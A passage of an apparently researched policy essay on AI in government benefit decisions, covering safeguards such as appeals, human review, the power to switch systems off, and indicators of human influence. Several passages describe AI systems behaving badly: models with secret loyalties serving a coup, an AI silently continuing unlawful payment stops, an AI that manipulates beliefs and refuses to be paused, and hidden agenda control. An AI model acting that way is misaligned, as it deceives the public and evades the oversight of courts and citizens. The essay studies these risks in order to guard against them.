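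In one way, though, people who all live on the same payment might be better protected. Robodebt began when Australia's social services minister was promising to be a "strong welfare cop", and Dutch officials became harsher after the public learned of a large benefit fraud by people from abroad. Politicians would find it harder to turn voters against recipients if every voter were one. People would also quickly notice a mistake that affected everybody. The greater danger would be a mistake that affected 1% of people, or only the government's opponents, while everyone else was still paid.

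Victoria Legal Aid took the Australian government to court even though the government helped fund the organisation. This gives some reason to hope that public money doesn't have to prevent a challenge if the government can't choose which cases the lawyers take.

These were also simple systems by the standards of 2026. A modern AI system could have read the student's payslips and avoided Robodebt's error. But lawyers defeated Robodebt partly because anyone could understand averaging and see why it was wrong. If an AI system weighs thousands of details differently in each case, its victims may not find a rule they can all challenge together.

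### Rights to a human decision and an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, for consent and for decisions that a country's law authorises, as long as there are measures to protect people's rights. A government can therefore pass a law that lets AI decide on benefits, if the law includes such measures.

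The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, because an agency could have an official sign whatever the computer produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score that leads officials to stop a family's benefits.

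A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see.

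Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision. People can ask an organisation to explain the main reasons for a decision that harmed them and what part a high-risk AI system played in it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and health care, so the article would cover the mother whose operation the authority refused. But the EU has postponed most of its rules on such systems until December 2027, so she probably can't rely on this right before then.

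An explanation helps a patient only if somebody can act on it. Article 86 doesn't require the authority to change its decision or to stop treating other patients the same way. Australia's experience suggests that when a tribunal rejects a method, the agency should have to appeal within a few weeks or stop using it altogether. The agency should also have to publish the ruling and reopen similar cases itself, since many people never appeal.

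### Keep paying during the appeal

People who lose their only income while they appeal can't hold out for long. The US Supreme Court recognised this in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it ruled that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Six years later it refused to extend this protection to disability benefits, partly because people who lost them might be able to get other help. Someone living on AI rents, with nothing else to claim, would be more like the welfare recipients.

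From 2006, the Dutch tax authority stopped childcare benefits on suspicion and then asked parents for information, a practice that the highest administrative court found unlawful in March 2017, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022). Many parents could no longer pay for childcare while they waited.

Suppose 1,000 households appeal against losing $1,500 a month, each appeal takes three months, and 400 of the households win. If the agency keeps paying everyone during the appeals, it pays $2.7 million to the 600 households that lose, and could slowly recover some of it. If it stops the payments instead, the 400 households that win each go without $4,500 they were entitled to. Having to keep paying also gives the agency a reason to decide appeals quickly, which it lacks once payments have stopped.

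Fines for lateness are a weaker incentive. Dutch courts had ordered the compensation office to pay penalties when it missed deadlines, but in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that the penalties no longer worked. Palmen accepted this in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) and wrote that the system couldn't handle so many victims in time. The penalties came out of public money and didn't give the office more staff.

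### Why a reviewer needs independence from the AI

Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when a person was involved, but still far too often. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that, by the end of the state's review, 85% of the findings MiDAS made alone had turned out to be wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a person took some part. The cases may have differed in other ways. Still, staff who followed the system's rules had to find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered, whatever they thought of the case.

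In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to trust the computer too much, or overrule it in the wrong cases. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and giving officials someone else to blame.

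The problem gets worse when reviewers use AI. Suppose the health authority's AI wrongly refuses 500 patients, and all of them appeal. If a doctor reads the original records and recognises 80% of the mistakes, 100 patients will still have the wrong decision. If the doctor instead reads a summary by the same AI, which repeats its mistake nine times out of ten, about 450 will still have the wrong decision, even though all 500 received the human review they were legally entitled to.

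If judges use AI to summarise files, using a different company's model from the agency's would help, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one large set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The judges could therefore still make the same mistakes as the agency they are supposed to check.

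Banning AI from reviews would be a mistake, though. Dutch officials and judges treated parents unjustly for years without its help, and an independent AI system could search thousands of refusals for patterns a person would miss. It would be safer to let AI find cases that deserve another look, but have a person read the original documents and reach a view before seeing the AI's answer. That person also needs enough time, the legal power to reverse the decision and a job that doesn't depend on agreeing with the agency. If reviewers almost never reverse anything, either the system is extremely accurate or the review isn't working, and having outsiders check a sample of cases could show which.

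### Keep the ability to switch the system off

A court can order an agency to stop using an AI system only if someone else can do the work. Michigan's unemployment agency cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS. If every public service made similar cuts, judges might hesitate to suspend an unlawful system because doing so would also stop payments.

If an authority makes a million decisions a year and a person needs half an hour for each, replacing the AI completely would take more than 300 full-time staff. About 30 people could decide a random tenth of the cases without AI, which would keep their skills up and let the authority compare their decisions with the AI's. In an emergency, they could handle the most urgent cases and train others.

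Records matter as much as staff. In November 2019, a minister promised Dutch parents their files within a month. They were still asking for them in March 2026, as Jimmy Dijk, an opposition politician, complained in Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026). Because records were missing, money may also have gone to the wrong people. The newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without good reason, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Palmen disputes this and argues that nobody can tell from the surviving records of letters who was really a victim. For each automated decision, an agency should keep the data, the instructions and the exact version of the model, and a court or archive should hold a copy that the agency can't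 alter.

Expiry dates can force politicians to reconsider powers they have handed over. Since 1689, the British Parliament has kept control of the army partly by passing laws on military discipline that lapse unless it renews them, at first usually every year and now every five years. A legislature could do the same with any law that lets AI decide on benefits, policing or taxes. But renewal becomes a formality if the agency using the AI has dismissed everyone who could make those decisions instead. Before each renewal vote, the legislature should therefore ask for proof that staff can still take over.

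### Whom government AI obeys

Courts can overturn a decision only if the government's systems carry out the ruling. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a leader or a small group could use AI to seize power without the many people whose cooperation has been necessary until now, including officials, soldiers and police. Palmen wrote her memo because she thought the payments had been stopped illegally. An AI system in her place might have kept stopping them without telling anyone.

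The paper describes three dangers. A head of government could openly replace officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden while the model spread through the government and the army. A small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. None of this has happened, and the argument depends on AI systems being capable enough to replace most of the people a coup needs.

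Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, and to test whether the systems obey them. They say that government AI should not serve partisan interests, that armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and that nobody should command enough military AI to take power alone. They also want independent experts to check AI systems for secret loyalties, and legislatures to have their own technical staff.

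Some evidence suggests that experts can find a hidden aim. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue one and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed because it could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. A government that buys AI as an online service could have the same limited access as the fourth team, and a real conspirator would probably try harder to hide the aim than these researchers did.

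A rule that government AI must refuse unlawful orders would require the AI to judge what is lawful. If it refused a valid order from a new government, voters would lose control that way too. A safer rule might let the AI decline to act and alert a court, but never act on its own to stop the government. Ordinary payments should continue while the court decides.

These questions became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its AI not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours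 surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Benefits show how a task can turn into governing. Calculating one person's entitlement is a task, but a system that applies the same mistaken rule to 433,000 people is making policy, even if no minister decided to delegate it. Public statements in favour of human control don't establish who could stop such a system. For any agency, one can ask which official or judge has the authority to suspend its AI, whether they could do so without the supplier's help, and when somebody last did.

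## Test the whole arrangement before relying on it

A country could pass each check separately and still fail when several pressures arrive together. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, it becomes harder for them to keep influence over the other two. A simple calculation roughly shows how the pressures on a protest combine, and working through one bad year on paper can show where a particular country would fail.

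### How the pressures combine

This example and its numbers were invented for this text. Suppose the amount each person would pay to put a grievance right is spread evenly across the population from $0 to $4,000 (G). Someone who protests alone has a 30% chance (d) of being punished by the authorities and losing $12,000 (L), or eight months of a $1,500 monthly payment. The expected loss is $3,600, so only the tenth of the population who would pay more than that to put their grievance right would protest.

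A crowd makes each person safer. If a share x of the population protests, but people see only a fraction m of the true turnout, the expected loss falls from dL to dL(1 − mx). If k stands for dL/G, which is 0.9 here, turnout settles where

x = 1 − k(1 − mx)

When people can see the whole crowd (m = 1), the first 10% to join reduce everyone's expected loss by a tenth, to $3,240. Turnout rises to 19%, which reduces the loss again, and this continues until everyone has joined. If news sources and AI assistants hide half the crowd (m = 0.5), the first 10% look like 5%. Turnout then rises to 14.5% and eventually levels off at about 18%.

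| Situation | k | m | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see the whole crowd | 0.9 | 1 | 100% |
| People see half the crowd | 0.9 | 0.5 | 18% |
| People see half the crowd, but the law protects half the income at risk | 0.45 | 0.5 | 71% |
| People see the whole crowd, but facial recognition raises the chance of punishment to 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Facial recognition, half the crowd hidden and half the income protected | 0.75 | 0.5 | 40% |

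In the fourth row, a lone protester's expected loss is $6,000, more than anyone's grievance is worth. Nobody goes first, so honest news doesn't help because there is no crowd to report. Everyone could march safely if they all set out at once, but the march would unravel if even 1% stayed home.

The pressures multiply together, so easing one can offset another. Halving the income people could lose has the same effect as halving their chance of punishment. It also limits the damage from hidden information. Hiding half the crowd lowers turnout by 82 percentage points when income is unprotected, but by only 29 points when half of it is protected. A country that can't quickly make its AI assistants more honest could recover much of the lost turnout by protecting people's income.

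The model's exact percentages mean little. In the model, everyone marches whenever k is below 1 and the whole population can see the crowd, but real campaigns rarely involve more than a few percent of the population. One reason for the lower turnout is that people free ride, leaving the protest to others, as some Hong Kong students seem to have done.

The model also leaves out organisations, which can reduce the loss by paying for lawyers or lending members money, and it ignores anger at repression. If seeing a neighbour lose her income doubled everyone's sense of grievance, k would fall by half and the punishment could backfire. Most importantly, the model calculates only turnout, not whether the government responds. A government that needs nothing from the public could ignore 71% of the population as easily as 18%.

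### One payment stops after a march

Bank regulators test whether banks would survive an imaginary recession. A legislature, an auditor or a citizens' group could test a country's institutions in a similar way.

Suppose the mother whose operation the health authority refused helps organise a lawful march by 5,000 patients. Her household receives $1,500 a month from a public fund, needs at least $900 a month, and has $1,800 in savings. The morning after the march, the payment agency stops the payments, citing an eligibility check. The country's main AI assistant has also stopped mentioning the march. She appeals the same day.

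| | Who can act without safeguards | Who can act with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The mother can appeal to the agency that stopped her money. The other marchers don't know what has happened to her. | The agency can't stop the money without a court order, so she is still being paid. Her patients' association can warn its members and find a lawyer. |
| Day 30 | The agency's AI has rejected her appeal, and half her savings are gone. Marchers who have heard about her can still protest, but many are afraid to. | A reviewer outside the agency has read the original documents. Auditors have found that the assistant leaves out the march, and local reporters have published their findings. |
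| Day 365 | Her savings ran out ten months ago. She may have dropped the appeal or promised to stop organising. A court could still rule for her, if someone else paid for the case. | A court has ruled on the agency's method and ordered it to reopen similar cases. Voters know what happened before the next election. |

In the version without safeguards, day 60 matters most because that is when the savings run out. A favourable ruling on day 365 would get her the missing money, but it wouldn't bring back the protest. With safeguards, she doesn't need to win quickly because her family can live normally while she waits.

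Removing the safeguards one at a time shows how much depends on each. Without the rule that keeps payments going, she has a lawyer and publicity but can wait only 60 days. Without the association, she still receives payments and can afford to wait, but she may never learn that the agency tried to cut off 40 other organisers. Without the independent reviewer, the case is public, but nobody can order the agency to stop.

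The next step is to look for a single decision that would disable several safeguards at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes much of humanity's past resilience to its many different parts, which didn't all fail in the same way. In the fictional country, an emergency decree might let the agency stop payments without a court order, freeze the association's bank account and ban the next march. If so, all three safeguards depend on whatever prevents the government from declaring an emergency.

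In the hardest version of the test, the government ignores the court, so a country can't pass by relying on its government to obey the law. The outcome depends on whose orders the payment system follows and whether the public can still withhold anything the government needs.

A country could also rehearse part of the scenario. Suppose 200 volunteers agree that the agency may stop their payments without warning during the next year, while an independent custodian holds enough money to repay them. Observers could record how long each volunteer waits for an explanation, a human reviewer and the missing money. The volunteers know they will be repaid and the government isn't trying to silence them, so a rehearsal would test the procedures but not people's courage or the government's restraint.

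### How long it took in Canada

The Canadian government's freeze on accounts linked to the truck drivers' protests is a real case that can be traced day by day in a similar way. The government invoked the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022. According to testimony to Parliament, financial companies froze about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products, holding about C$8 million in total.

The freeze was meant to change people's behaviour. The RCMP, Canada's national police, wrote in *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022) that it had used the order to "strongly encourage individuals to leave the illegal protests". The deputy finance minister, Michael Sabia, also said that the protesters only had to leave, as reported in CP24's *Deputy finance minister says protests came at delicate time for Canada's economy*.

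Banks began to unfreeze accounts on day 8, according to the Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), and two days later the government announced that it would end the emergency. By day 30, most of the people affected could use their money again. By day 365, no court had ruled on whether the government had acted lawfully. The public inquiry required after any use of the Act reported at about that time and concluded that the government had met the legal standard.

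The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, almost two years after the freeze. The judge criticised the government for not requiring "some objective standard" before banks froze accounts (meadowlakeNOW). He also found the ban on assemblies so broad that it covered people who only wanted to stand outside parliament with a placard. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in January 2026 (Global News' *Use of Emergencies Act to stop ‘Freedom Convoy’ unreasonable* (2026)). But on 22 October the Supreme Court announced that it would hear the government's appeal (CCLA's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026)), so the law remains unsettled 56 months after the freeze.

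The government had some reason to act quickly. Trucks had blocked central Ottawa for about three weeks and obstructed important border crossings, and many residents wanted them gone. The freeze was also short, and people with wages or relatives to rely on could wait a week. But the pressure worked within days while the courts took years, so the rulings can protect only future protesters. The courts ruled because the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) and another independent group brought cases against the government.

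Requiring a judge's approval helps only if institutions must get it before they act. In 2020, Nigeria's central bank ordered banks to freeze accounts belonging to people involved in the #EndSARS protests against police brutality. The central bank acted without a court order and got a judge's approval five days later, according to Peoples Gazette's *#EndSARS* (2020).

### Warning signs to measure every year

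Five measurements would show whether a country was becoming more like the fictional country without safeguards. The alarm levels in the table are judgements, because no research has established at what level the danger begins.

| What to measure | How to count it | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Income from one revocable payer | The share of a typical household's income that a single body could stop | It passes half and is still rising |
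| Months a household can last without that income | Savings and other reserves, divided by essential monthly spending | Reserves run out before an appeal would end |
| News through the top providers | The share of people who get most of their news through the two largest owners | It passes half, or the two owners answer to one regulator |
| Days to an independent ruling | The time from a stopped payment to a decision by someone outside the agency | It is longer than most households can last |
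| Freedom of association | A country's score, and what happened to people who joined critical groups | The score falls, or members lose payments |

The second and fourth measurements have to be compared with each other, because a 90-day wait for a ruling is bearable for a family that can last six months but not for one that can last six weeks.

#### Income and reserves

No index measures how much of people's income a single organization could stop. National household surveys already record wages, pensions and benefits separately, so statisticians could add up the payments that a single ministry, company or bank could stop. They should count three benefits as one source of income if all three arrive through the same payment system.

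Better data exist on household reserves. The World Bank's Global Findex survey has begun asking how long people could cover household expenses if they lost their main source of income, according to CGAP's *Measuring Financial Health*. The World Bank (2025) reports that about a third of adults in low- and middle-income countries could do so for more than two months. Most of the others would be unable to cover their expenses long before a court like Canada's had ruled.

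The real position may be worse than the survey suggests. Its question covers borrowing, selling possessions and help from friends and family as well as savings. These would help a single organiser whose payment stopped, but much less if the government stopped paying her whole town, because her friends would have lost their income too. The survey also doesn't test whether people could reach their savings if their bank froze the account.

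#### News

The Reuters Institute's yearly *Digital News Report* is the best starting point for news. In 2026, 54% of people across 48 markets got news from social media and video networks, compared with 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Adding AI chatbots to social media and video raises the 54% only to 56%, so social media companies have more influence over access to news than AI assistants do.

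These percentages overlap because most people use several sources, and they don't show how many people rely on one owner. Researchers could measure this better by grouping services by owner, counting Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp as one, and asking people where they would look if one owner's services left something out.

The test should also measure whether people check what they read. The Reuters Institute found that across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines. This gap is mostly because few people use chatbots for news. If chatbot use grows and the share who click through doesn't, more people will rely on answers without regularly checking the sources.

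#### Rulings

Courts often publish how long cases take. European countries calculate a "disposition time" by dividing the number of unresolved cases by the number resolved in a year and multiplying by 365. A court with 5,000 unresolved cases that resolves 10,000 a year has a disposition time of about 183 days. Cases against the payment agency need a separate figure, because a court might resolve most parking disputes in a month but take three years over a challenge to the agency. That figure should include the time from the day the money stops, since people may wait months before they can go to court.

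#### Freedom of association

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries on hundreds of features of democracy with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) reports that freedom of association was substantially worse in 24 countries in 2025 than ten years earlier and better in five. The same comparison for 2000 showed improvement in 54 countries and decline in two. In the decade to 2025, the rule of law also worsened in 22 countries and improved in seven, and government censorship of the media worsened in 44.

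A country's score can fall for years without the country appearing in these totals. V-Dem counts a decline only if the score has fallen by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the uncertainty ranges of the earlier and later scores don't overlap. Someone judging a country should therefore look at its score each year.

It also helps to look at separate scores rather than the overall level of democracy. In the United States, the score for how well the legislature can constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while the scores for elections stayed stable. Someone who checked only whether elections were free would have missed that decline. But the scores are expert judgements and don't specifically measure control over people's income or AI assistants, so they can't replace the other four measurements.

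### Proposals to measure human influence directly

Researchers have begun to propose ways to measure how much people still decide, but no measure is widely accepted. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, call a group decisive if its agreement is enough to determine the outcome of a decision, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive groups, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of their members are human.

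Suppose three doctors at the health authority vote on each operation, and two votes decide. Any two doctors form a minimal decisive group. If an AI system replaces one doctor, the other two can still approve an operation even if it votes no. If AI systems replace two doctors, those systems can refuse an operation even if the remaining doctor votes for it. The worst case in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal group that decides everything.

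An AI system can also gain influence without a vote by choosing which options people see. If it shows the three doctors only the cheaper treatments, they still cast all the votes but have little to choose from. Boudreaux calls this "agenda control" in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) and warns that it would be practically invisible. An assistant that doesn't mention a march influences what the public discusses in the same way.

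Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. An inspector could also test a reviewer directly by adding 100 known incorrect refusals to the reviewer's caseload and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in important decisions, and checks on whether an organisation could return decisions to people. These would be useful additions to a stress test, but they mostly concern people inside institutions. Three human doctors could refuse the mother's operation as unfairly as three AI systems, so the test also needs figures on appeals and protest.

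Other proposals are less ready to use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a scale of effective human agency from 0 to 1, but doesn't specify how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and studies an AI system that tries to increase this power for everyone. As side effects, the system might manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to be paused. The paper doesn't examine people's power to influence each other, which protests depend on.

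*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes combining many observations into one measure of how unequally AI distributes power. A single number would be easy to follow from year to year, but an average can hide a failure that matters more than everything else. A country that scored 0.9 on four of the five warning signs and 0 on the last would average 0.72, which looks respectable. If the zero was for freedom of association, the mother would have her income, honest news and a court that rules quickly, but she would have no lawful way to organise the march.
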